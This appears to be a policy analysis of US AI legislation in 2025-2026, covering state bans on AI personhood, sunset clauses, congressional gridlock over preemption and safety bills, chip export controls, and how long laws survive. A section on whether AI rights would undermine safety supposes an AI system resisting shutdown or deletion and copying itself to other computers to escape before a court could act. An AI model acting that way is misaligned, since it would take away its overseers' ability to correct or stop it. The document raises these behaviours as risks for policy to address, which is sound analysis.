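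Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri later copied Utah's wording. Rost found that they used the same 11 categories and definitions. The Washington bill came three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights, and the bill's sponsor, Hunter Abell, called it a response to "a radical, anti-development agenda." The bill lists AI alongside weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects.

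In these cases, legislators attached AI to an older dispute, which was the main reason they acted. Legislators who wanted to stop a lawsuit on behalf of a lake also settled the legal status of AI, and they had little reason to discuss AI's status separately.

The Nonhuman Rights Project, the group behind the elephant case, has challenged Utah's law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) argues that the law is vague and unconstitutional. The group had earlier objected that the ban took away the power of courts and local legislatures to recognize nonhuman rights-holders. The case was still pending in spring 2026. A ruling about animals or lakes could decide what Utah's courts may do about AI.

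### Blame, marriage and the image of God

The more recent bills are about AI itself, and their sponsors most often say they want to stop companies from blaming software for harm. Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma Republican behind House Bill 3546, wanted to ensure companies "can't shift off any accidents onto the AI," according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight over who should*. Similarly, a Kentucky proposal from Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, would stop people from escaping responsibility for crimes by using AI to commit them, according to *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026).

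Sponsors also mention people who fall in love with chatbots. Claggett showed a reporter a post about a woman in Japan who had married an AI partner. Michele Reneau, the Tennessee House sponsor, cited suicides among people with strong attachments to chatbots, as well as chatbots on election ballots and companies with AI "CEOs" (Tennessee House Republicans, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026).

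Religious arguments are common too. When asked what separates people from machines, Claggett cited the "imago dei," the belief that God made humans in God's image. Pody wanted to draw a line between AI and "God-created life." A Christian advocacy group, North Dakota Family Alliance Legislative Action, testified that personhood belongs to those with God-given rights. At least two North Dakota residents sent their legislators the same paragraph about human dignity, which suggests an organized campaign.

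But religious groups did not all agree. The director of the North Dakota Catholic Conference testified against Christensen's bill before the Senate rewrote it. The earlier version tried to reserve personhood for human beings, which raised awkward questions about corporations and government agencies. The final version kept organizations as persons and excluded AI, nature, animals and objects.

Some supporters worried mainly about safety. One North Dakota resident warned that machines might want rights once they knew they were smarter than humans, and cited Elon Musk on the dangers of AI. In Ohio, the Alliance for Secure AI praised Claggett's bill for closing a "dangerous loophole" on liability. The opposition came from TechNet, an industry group whose members include several leading AI companies. It objected to the bill's definition and to the liability rules, which it called "an existential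 risk" for developers.

### How little time the bans took

Two North Dakota legislative committees spent about 55 minutes on the ban. The House committee heard testimony for ten minutes and met for three minutes the next day to vote. The Senate committee held a hearing of about 25 minutes, not counting nine spent waiting for the sponsor, and later spent 17 minutes on amendments and a vote. A bill that needs so little time can pass without taking the place of other bills, so a long fight over abortion is unlikely to keep it off the agenda.

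The bans pass quickly partly because they create no agency and most of them impose no duties on companies. They are also unlikely to conflict with President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI rules. Maynard did not expect trouble from the order because none of his bills regulated how businesses use AI, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026).

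Maynard's ban passed the Oklahoma House 94 to 2 and cleared a Senate committee in April 2026, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Despite this support, it then stalled, as did his bills on chatbots for minors and on government use of AI. Maynard said that many bills got stuck in the Senate that year.

Maynard can run only eight bills a year, so the personhood ban also took a slot that could have gone to another AI bill. This is a small case of one AI issue displacing another.

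### Whether a ban settles who is liable

The strongest reason to ban AI personhood early is that people harmed by AI need to know whom they can sue. The law professor Sital Kalantry told SAN that if a self-driving car were a legal person, an injured pedestrian might have trouble suing the company that built it. Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami agreed that making programs legal persons would create serious liability problems.

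But neither thought the danger was close. Kalantry called it "very premature" to decide whether AI should have rights, and Froomkin said personhood was not the biggest issue. No American state now treats AI systems as legal persons, so a company cannot yet escape a lawsuit by claiming that its AI system is legally responsible instead. Froomkin was more concerned that some states' laws do not make clear whether a chatbot is a product or a service, because different liability rules apply to each.

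Tennessee's ban on AI personhood prevents an AI system from being a defendant but does not establish whether the developer, the seller or the user has to pay for harm it causes. Ohio's bill would make users or developers responsible for any such harm. TechNet replied that product liability law already covers defective design, while Scott said that law generally does not apply to software because software is not a physical object. A legislator who cares mainly about liability would therefore do more by settling whether product liability law covers software than by ruling on whether AI is conscious.

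### The case for an expiry date

None of the laws and bills in Rost's survey has a sunset clause, which would make it expire unless legislators renewed it. Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but he objects that the science could change while the law stays the same. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade.

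Rost proposes two remedies. Oklahoma could have banned AI personhood for ten years and then required a new vote. Alternatively, a law could require legislators to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. He also points to Britain, which set up a committee to advise on animal sentience as knowledge improves.

Rost uses the Dickey Amendment of 1996 to show how a law can discourage research it does not forbid. The amendment, named after the same Arkansas congressman as the rider on embryo research, barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using money to promote gun control. Studies of gun violence remained legal, but Rost reports that funding for them fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years. He worries that regulators could likewise treat the question of AI consciousness as closed.

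The comparison is fairly weak, as Rost partly acknowledges. Congress controlled the agency's budget, so officials had good reason to fear losing funding. States have much less power over research on AI consciousness, some of which companies do themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic published work on representations inside its model that resemble emotions and affect its behavior, though the researchers did not conclude that the model feels anything. A ban in Idaho is unlikely to stop such work.

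A better argument for a sunset clause is Adler and Wilkerson's point that temporary laws make legislators revisit a subject. Few voters care about AI welfare, so a legislator has little reason to reopen a permanent ban even if the evidence changes. If renewal took as much committee time as North Dakota's original bill, it would take less than an hour every ten years.

However, a scheduled vote does not guarantee a real debate. Congress has to renew the embryo research rider every year, and it has mostly copied the old wording. Rost's second proposal might prompt more debate, because a scientific finding would give legislators something new to discuss.

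If a ban on AI personhood expired, AI systems would not become persons. They would return to their present position in most states, where no law specifically addresses the question. Someone worried about liability could still object that companies and courts need a permanent rule. To address this concern, a legislature could make the liability rules permanent and let only the ban expire. The objection is stronger against a bill like Ohio's, where a single expiry date would end both.

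### Whether AI rights would make AI less safe

Some people oppose AI rights because they fear that if a dangerous AI system had a right to continue existing, the law might forbid shutting it down. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the physicist Max Tegmark and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division.

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that American law could allow both. They assume for the sake of argument that some future AI system is a natural person, the legal category to which humans belong, with a fundamental right to continued existence. Their argument then has three steps:

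1. Having a right does not mean always getting one's way. Courts regularly balance one person's rights against another's, and humans have a right to protection from catastrophic harm.
2. The government can restrict a person's rights if it follows a fair procedure, which lawyers call due process. For an AI system, this could include periodic or continual safety reviews.
3. An off-switch that suspends a system and saves its weights and current state takes away much less than a kill switch that deletes it forever. The law could therefore permit a mandatory off-switch in almost every situation where safety required one, even if it made permanent deletion difficult.

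They add that rights might make it easier to shut a system down. An advanced system has a reason to resist if it expects people to delete it whenever they like, but it might cooperate if it expects a fair review and a chance to resume running. They do not want anyone to build such systems, and describe their proposal as a plan B in case someone does.

The distinction between suspending and deleting a system answers much of the objection about the off-switch. It also suggests that a "kill switch" bill like Senator Kennedy's would conflict less with AI welfare if it required only suspension. But suspension is much kinder than deletion only if someone eventually turns the system back on, and a system judged permanently dangerous might stay in storage forever.

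Courts may also be too slow, because a system that could copy itself to other computers in minutes might escape before a court could hold a hearing. The law could let officials act first and have the hearing afterward, as it sometimes does in emergencies involving people, but officials would still need to notice the danger in time.

The argument about cooperation is less certain than the legal one. It holds only if an AI system cares about its future, understands the law and trusts people to keep their promises. A system with goals that conflict with human interests might accept the rights and resist anyway.

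An off-switch also does not address what a system could do with other rights. If natural personhood let it own property, hire lawyers and publish political arguments, it could gain influence long before anyone had grounds to suspend it. Even if the law allowed shutdown, people who had come to see the system as a person might refuse to carry it out. Someone could accept all of Alexander and Simon's arguments about shutdown and still oppose AI personhood for these reasons.

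Modest forms of AI welfare conflict less with the ability to shut AI systems down. A rule against needlessly causing AI systems distress would not require giving them property rights or a right to continued existence, and it would still allow an off-switch. The enacted bans on AI personhood do not resolve the conflict, because none of them requires developers to build an off-switch.

### Forecasts of a culture war over AI rights

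Lucius Caviola, Jonathan Birch and other researchers have forecast serious social conflict over whether AI systems are sentient. Millions of people may form close relationships with chatbots and believe the chatbots deserve protection. Companies would lose money if they had to grant that protection, and people worried about safety might see it as dangerous. Because experts may never agree on which systems are conscious, neither side could easily prove the other wrong. In one version of the forecast, Democrats support AI rights and Republicans oppose them.

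Americans were already divided over AI sentience in 2023, when the Sentience Institute, a research group, found that 38 percent thought AI could become sentient, 24 percent thought it never could, and the rest were unsure. More than half opposed legal rights for AI, and 38 percent favored them. In a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39 percent considered it possible that future AI systems would be conscious, and 27 percent considered it implausible.

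Legislators have been far less divided than the public. If the Oklahoma House had voted in the same proportions as respondents to the 2023 survey, more than 30 members would have opposed the ban, but only two did. The comparison is imperfect, since someone might support a few legal rights for AI but not personhood. In another survey, people were more willing to give robots basic rights, such as access to energy, than civil rights, such as voting or owning property. Many people who favor AI rights may also not care enough to contact a legislator about them.

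The votes do not yet show a clear division between the parties:

- In North Dakota, 78 Republicans voted for the final bill and none against. Democrats split, with seven in favor and five against.
- In Idaho, Democrats held 12 House seats and seven Senate seats. At least five House Republicans therefore voted against the ban, and at least two Democratic senators voted for it.
- In Tennessee, the six votes against the ban in the Senate equal the number of Democrats there, so that vote may have followed party lines. The House vote clearly did not.
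- In Utah, the Senate divided by party, but over a bill that was largely about nature.

Republicans have sponsored most of the bans, but no prominent group of Democrats has taken up the cause of AI rights, and Camuel's proposal would give a ban a Democratic sponsor. The issue therefore lacks the opposing sides that a culture war needs. If Carmines and Stimson are right that voters follow politicians, most voters will have no party position to adopt until well-known politicians disagree.

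This is evidence against a culture war in 2026, but only weak evidence against one later. The forecasts concern a time when AI systems seem much more like people and more voters are attached to them. In a Center for Democracy and Technology survey of about 1,000 high school students, 19 percent said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with an AI. The share who had one themselves is probably much smaller, but all of these students will be old enough to vote within about four years.

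The arguments sponsors make for a ban could also affect whether the parties divide over it. Members of both parties can support holding companies responsible for their software. But if the best-known argument is that God made humans and not machines, secular voters may start to associate the ban with religious conservatives, and some may oppose it for that reason. Tying the ban to the status of embryos, as Tennessee's original bill did, would give secular voters a stronger reason to oppose it.

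## Why Congress struggled to pass AI legislation in 2025 and 2026

Congress passed no general law on AI safety in 2025 or 2026, although members introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The most ambitious were frameworks that proposed general rules for AI companies, and none of them got out of committee in either chamber, according to The Center Square. Culture-war disputes might have taken up the time these bills needed, but so might a war, a government shutdown and an election. The bills might also have failed even with enough time, because members disagreed about what a law should do.

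### The attempts to block state AI laws

The most persistent dispute was over preemption. In 2025 Republicans tried to use the budget bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The sponsors linked the moratorium to federal broadband money to satisfy the Senate's limits on what a budget bill can contain. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The 99 senators might have had "99 different reasons" for their votes, Jackson (2025) wrote in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?*

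*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were promoting similar language again by November. Supporters hoped to add the language to the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders released the final text in December without it. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the proposal "a terrible provision," according to a news story that the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) reposted. Trump said he would issue an executive order instead.

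He signed the order that month, and it directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot override state laws by itself, so the White House still needed Congress to override them.

### The plans of 2026

In March 2026 the White House published an AI framework for Congress to turn into law. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, said only Congress could give companies the certainty they needed, according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). The administration also criticized AI laws that states were passing, including some from Republican legislators.

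The table compares the White House framework with three later plans. Its details come from Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026), Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Duball's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (2026), and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

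| Plan | Rules for companies | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Some safeguards, with an emphasis on helping the industry | Overrides them |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June | Large developers publish safety plans that cover catastrophic risks | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
| Blackburn package, July | Child safety rules, and limits on AI copies of people's voices and images | Overrides at least some of them |
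| Senate negotiators' draft, September | A duty of care, and a federal power to block unsafe models | Overrides them |

The bipartisan bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan began as a draft on June 4. It would have pre-empted only state laws on developing AI, so states could presumably still have regulated how employers or schools use it. The draft would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Leaders of both parties told The Center Square that they wanted something more robust.

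Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, built her package on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). In 2024, the Senate passed a larger bill containing KOSA by 91 votes to 3, but KOSA died in the House. Blackburn added preemption to suit the Trump administration. She and Cruz met Trump at the White House on July 20 but left without a final endorsement, Duball reports. In June, the House had advanced its own version of KOSA without the Senate's duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

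Interest in AI safety then rose sharply. Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, began working on a safety bill, largely because a researcher had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI was getting out of control. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) described the talks on September 10. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that by the next day the senators were disagreeing about how far the bill should go.

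Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. He and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, spoke at an event in Washington on September 15 and called for restrictions on AI. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax." On September 29, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks were at a standstill.

### Five explanations

Politicians and reporters gave at least five reasons for these failures. Each one implies a different pattern of events.

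| Explanation | What should have happened if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Too little time | Bills with enough support waited for a vote and died when the calendar ran out. |
| Other issues took priority | AI bills stalled while Congress dealt with something else, then moved again. |
| Division between the parties | Each party had its own bill, and one party blocked the other's. |
| Division within the parties | Bills stalled even where one party had enough votes to pass them alone. |
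| Disagreement over preemption | Bills that overrode state laws failed, and bills that left those laws alone did better. |

### Too little time

Congress was short of time in 2026. On July 21, the House and Senate had 33 shared working days left that year, according to Duball, or about one day in five until the end of December. House Speaker Mike Johnson then cancelled two weeks of votes in September. If each week had included four shared working days, the cancellation removed eight of the 33, about a quarter. A five-day fight over gender would have taken 15 percent of the original 33 days.

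Even 25 days would have been enough to pass one bill with broad support. If a few senators object, leaders can file a motion to end debate, hold a vote on it two days later, and then allow up to 30 more hours of debate. They may have to do this twice, once to take up the bill and once to pass it, which could take a week or two.

The Senate can pass a bill in minutes by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents this. John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican, planned to try it on September 16 with a bill that would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" under their own control. He thought a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably afterward too, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A crowded calendar therefore gives sponsors a reason to choose narrow bills.

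No finished framework was waiting for a vote, so the explanation's main prediction failed. Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had considered July 29 for a markup, a session in which members amend and vote on bills. Markups use no floor time, but at the end of September Cruz said this one would have to wait until after the election because "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." Congress had also not passed a framework in 2025, when no national election shortened the calendar.

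### War, budgets and elections

Congress put other business ahead of AI at several points. The table draws on Bloomberg Government, Roll Call, R Street Institute's *Shutdown could delay Congress ‘getting serious’ about AI policy*, and Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026).

| Period | Competing business | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October and November 2025 | Government shutdown | Budget |
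| April 2026 | Iran war and government funding | War and budget |
| July 2026 | Defense bill, with disputes over Iran and voter ID | War, elections and partly culture war |
| September 2026 | Midterm campaign and other bills | Elections |

The shutdown offers a rough test of whether AI bills recovered once competing business ended. It held up the defense bill, a proposal from Cruz to let AI companies test products under looser federal rules, and Hawley's bill to evaluate the risks of advanced AI. The shutdown ended on November 12, 2025. The defense bill then passed the House 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on December 18, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Ten months after the shutdown, Hawley was still looking for enough support for his bill, and the shutdown can't explain why only the defense bill recovered, since it delayed both.

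The voter ID bill, the SAVE America Act, is the only item in the table with a strong connection to the culture war, because Trump wanted it to ban transgender athletes from women's sports. The Senate spent weeks on it that spring, soon after the White House published its AI framework. No AI framework bill had left committee, so the debate could not have displaced one from the floor.

In July, House Republicans also arranged to attach the voting bill to the annual defense bill before sending it to the Senate. This could have hurt AI legislation more than the spring debate did, because the defense bill was the most likely way for AI provisions to become law. But the defense bill's main problem was the Iran war. The bill passed the House by only 216 to 212 on July 22, and most Democrats opposed it because of the war, Lee reports. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week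 before for the same reason.

Trump had threatened to sign nothing else until the voting bill passed. The threat was weaker than it sounded because a bill that the president neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays, as long as Congress is in session. To stop an AI bill, Trump would have had to veto it or leave it unsigned until Congress adjourned.

War, budgets and elections therefore seem to have competed with AI for Congress's time much more than abortion or gender did. This judgment is based on news reports, because nobody appears to have published a count of floor hours by issue for these two years. The reports might also omit less visible competition, such as staff working on a gender bill instead of an AI bill.

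Priorities may have mattered more than the lack of time. On September 15, during the public alarm about AI, several Republican senators told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican senator, mentioned the tight schedule and other legislation, but separately said he did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote."

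### Division between the parties

The parties' leaders took opposite positions in September. Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate" and warned that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for Congress to act immediately to help slow AI down, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

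Members of both parties worked together on the bills. Hawley's partner on the testing bill was Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a kill switch for powerful models and authority for the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns. Obernolte and Trahan also came from different parties. Roll Call found that neither party had settled on a plan, so the main obstacle was not a conflict between a Republican plan and a Democratic one.

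Party competition gave Democrats a reason to wait. Senate Republicans needed at least seven Democratic votes to end debate on a bill. Democrats expected to win one or both chambers in November 2026, and NPR reported that they seemed willing to delay action until then. A Democrat who expected to write a stronger bill in 2027 had less reason to accept a compromise in 2026, even with a Republican who held similar views on AI.

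### Division within the parties

The House is the best test of this explanation because a majority there can pass a bill without the other party's votes. Republicans controlled the House and a Republican president had asked for an AI framework, but the House never passed one. House Republicans passed the defense bill in July with almost no Democratic support, so they could pass a controversial bill when their leaders wanted it enough.

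A small majority makes even minor divisions important. If two of the 216 members who voted for the defense bill had switched sides, it would have failed on a tie.

Republicans had substantial disagreements about AI. After a Los Angeles court found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive, Hawley called the verdict "hugely significant" and urged Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, did not think the verdict was a "bombshell," according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, rejected Trump's claim of a hoax but wanted the industry to design the first safety rules.

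Democrats were divided too. The Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* reported that some wanted a compromise with Republicans and others wanted sweeping regulation. In September, Jeffries cited Trahan's bill as an example of the party's work on AI, although other Democrats objected to it. These divisions do less to explain why Congress struggled in 2026, since Democrats controlled neither chamber's schedule.

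The House and Senate also disagreed on child safety, which was supposed to be the easy part of AI policy. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the Senate had passed KOSA 91 to 3 two years earlier, but the chambers could not agree on whether the bill should include a duty of care.

Division within the Republican Party explains Congress's struggle to pass AI legislation better than division between the parties does. Another, simpler reason is that the most powerful Republican leaders did not want new restrictions. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted companies to police themselves. Even if every other Republican had agreed on a safety bill, Johnson could have kept it off the House floor and Trump could have vetoed it.

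### Disagreement over preemption

Preemption failed twice in 2025, and the June draft and the Senate negotiators' September draft both included it. Cammack called it "one of the most difficult things that we navigate." Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who supported some preemption, said even its supporters disagreed on how much there should be, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argued that the country needed a framework and warned lawmakers not to let this one issue derail it.

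Congress cannot easily set preemption aside, because it is what many supporters of the industry want most from a federal law. A bill that added federal safety rules and left state laws in place would give them more regulation and nothing in return. Several states have already passed strict rules, so for people who want such rules, a weak federal law that overrode them could leave the country with less regulation than before. Both groups may therefore prefer no federal law to the wrong one, as many senators did in the dispute over cloning.

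The two sides have better prospects for a compromise than the senators who argued about embryos did, because preemption can last three years or ten and can cover all state AI laws or only those on model development. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, which suggests she might accept it with a strong one. Obernolte and Trahan tried such a compromise, but it won over few leaders.

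Supporters of state laws also come from both parties. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a research and advocacy group, told NPR that Republican states such as Texas, Florida and Utah had led the way in holding technology companies accountable. Adam Kovacevich, the tech lobbyist, complained about a "creep of blue state laws." Preemption therefore divides Republicans who want to protect companies from Democratic states' laws from those who want to keep the laws Republican states have passed.

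If preemption was the reason Congress struggled to pass AI legislation, bills without it should have done better. Hawley strongly opposed preemption, but his testing bill with Blumenthal stalled anyway. Preemption was a serious obstacle to the frameworks, but leaving it out was not enough to get a safety bill through Congress.

### How chip controls got into the defense bill

Most of the AI legislation Congress has passed since the release of ChatGPT has come through the annual defense bill, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The defense bill that Trump signed in December 2025 had a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies.

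It is still difficult to get a measure into the defense bill, as two attempts to control AI chip exports show. In 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before foreign ones. Microsoft supported it, and the chipmaker Nvidia opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). The House version did not include the act, and negotiators left it out of the final bill, MeriTalk reported.

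A year later, chip controls had much better prospects. In November 2026, a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month but soon returned, put the company's exports under scrutiny. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, November 16, 2026) reports that the department responded with a rule to close a loophole in the controls. By December 4, House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three export bills to the defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet passed the final defense bill.

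The defense bill was available in both years, so it cannot explain the difference. The scandal may have made it harder for Nvidia to resist new controls and given members a reason to act quickly. But the 2026 bills also differed from the GAIN AI Act, and one comparison is not enough to determine how much each factor mattered.

Chip controls also avoided the hardest dispute about AI, whether federal law should override state law, because states do not set export policy. Many Republicans who distrust regulation also support restrictions aimed at China. The September warnings about AI safety also created a sense of crisis and got senators talking, but the senators had no agreement to put into a must-pass bill.

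The December 8 text of the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has nine divisions, including one on forests and another on water projects, so a lack of space in the bill doesn't explain why Congress struggled to pass AI legislation. A sponsor with an agreed AI safety bill could have argued that it belonged there at least as much as forest policy.

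### What Democratic control changes

AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, but Democrats' victory in both chambers could considerably affect AI policy, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith suggests that the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight, but does not expect the patchwork of state laws to end.

When the new Congress begins in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not become law. Democrats will then choose which ones get hearings and votes. Cantwell, a critic of light regulation, would normally replace Cruz as chair of the Commerce Committee and control its agenda. House Democrats had already set up a panel, with Lieu among its members, to choose AI policies in case they won. Duball reported in July that they were also considering a formal bipartisan group on AI.

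With Democrats in control of the House schedule, a Republican Speaker will no longer be able to keep a safety bill off the floor. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate in the Senate. They will also have to settle their own disagreement over whether to compromise or pursue sweeping regulation, which mattered less when they had no power to pass either kind of bill.

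Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. A frontier safety bill that passed the House by a comfortable 260 to 175 would fall 30 votes short of an override. Child safety legislation has a better chance, since 91 senators voted for the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024, far more than an override requires.

Democrats could also put AI rules into a defense or spending bill, so that Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block the rules. In December 2020 he vetoed the defense bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Congress overrode the veto nine days later. An override would be harder if the defense bill remained as divisive as it was in July 2026.

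Democrats can investigate AI companies and the administration's dealings with them without Trump's signature, because committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas. To pass a new law, a deal with Trump may be more realistic than overriding his veto. Trump wants one national rulebook, and Democrats could agree to preempt some state laws in return for mandatory safety testing. They would have to convince members who consider any limit on state laws unacceptable, and Trump would have to accept rules that he said in September the country did not need.

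## Whether AI rules outlast changes of government

If Congress or a state passes an AI law, a later government may not keep it. Durability is how long a law or rule survives without being repealed, severely weakened or left unenforced. Culture-war disputes can affect durability as well as passage, because the opposing party has an extra reason to undo a rule that has become associated with such a dispute.

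Governments can end or weaken a rule in four ways:

- **Repeal** removes a law or part of it. A president can do the same to an executive order by revoking it, without asking Congress.
- **Amendment** changes the text, which can make a rule weaker or stronger.
- **Defunding** leaves the text alone but takes away the money to carry it out.
- **Non-enforcement** means that officials who could apply a rule choose not to.

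Non-enforcement is the easiest change to overlook, because a researcher who counts only repeals would record an unenforced law as intact. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The House approved the first version by 352 votes to 65. In January 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he later extended the instruction several times.

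### The chance that a law survives

Suppose a law has the same risk of repeal, h, every year. Its chance of surviving the first year is 1 − h. To last two years it has to avoid repeal in both, so the chance is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and after n years it is (1 − h)ⁿ. The table compares two invented laws, one with a yearly risk of 3 percent and the other 8 percent.

| Years since passage | Chance of survival, 3% risk | Chance of survival, 8% risk |
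|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 92% |
| 5 | 86% | 66% |
| 10 | 74% | 43% |
| 20 | 54% | 19% |

The difference between the two laws looks minor in the first year but becomes very large over time. The safer law has an even chance of lasting about 23 years, compared with about eight for the other.

The risk to a law rises just after its opponents win an election. Suppose the risk is 2 percent in a normal year and 20 percent in the year after a change of party control. With two such changes in a decade, the law's chance of surviving is 0.98⁸ × 0.8², or 54 percent. A constant risk of 5.6 percent, the average of those ten years, gives almost the same answer, 56 percent. But it doesn't show that most of the danger comes in two of those years, when the law's supporters would need to be ready.

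### When Congress repeals or amends laws

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. In its first ten years, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of ending or changing substantially, and about a 1 percent chance of ending, according to a discussion published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. At those rates, 34 to 40 percent of programs would end or change substantially within a decade. Programs were more vulnerable when the party balance in Congress had shifted since they began.

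About 15 percent of programs ended within 20 years. A constant annual risk of 1 percent would have ended 18 percent, so the risk seems to fall as programs age. The gap is small enough to come from rounding, but other researchers have also found that laws are less likely to end after about a decade.

The political scientist Jordan Ragusa tracked landmark laws passed between 1951 and 2006, counting a repeal whenever Congress formally removed at least one provision. The risk of repeal rose for about ten years after passage and then declined, as Ragusa explained in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). It was 25 percent lower when the parties shared control of the government, and 20 percent lower when the party that had passed the law still held at least one chamber. These reductions are proportional, so a 25 percent reduction would lower an 8 percent risk to 6 percent.

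In August 2010, Ragusa used the model to forecast what would happen to the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. He estimated a 52 percent chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of the law if Republicans won only the House that November. They did, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a tax-reporting rule that Ragusa had named as a likely target. Most of the law survived, even after Republicans won full control of the government in 2016 and tried to repeal it. Ragusa noted that the estimate was high mainly because the law was so long. Congress will probably remove something from a long AI law eventually too, which need not mean that the law has failed.

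Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead later catalogued 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012 in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), repeals were more common when the majority party was united and had just returned to power after a long time in the minority, and less common when the House and Senate were far apart politically. The Democrats who take over Congress in January 2027 fit this description poorly, because they will have spent only four years in the minority in the House and two in the Senate. Trump can also veto any repeal they pass.

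Researchers disagree about whether compromise makes a law last. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied amendments to major laws and found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified coalitions. In a later project report, they also concluded that Congress amended laws sooner if it had passed them under divided government. Ragusa found the opposite for repeal, at least when he followed the laws for long enough.

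Both findings could be true. A compromise may leave vague or awkward provisions that a later Congress has to fix, yet create few opponents who want the whole law repealed. Some amendments also strengthen a law. For AI safety advocates, early amendment is therefore less of a concern than early repeal, unless the amendment removes the law's main requirement.

### Groups that depend on a rule

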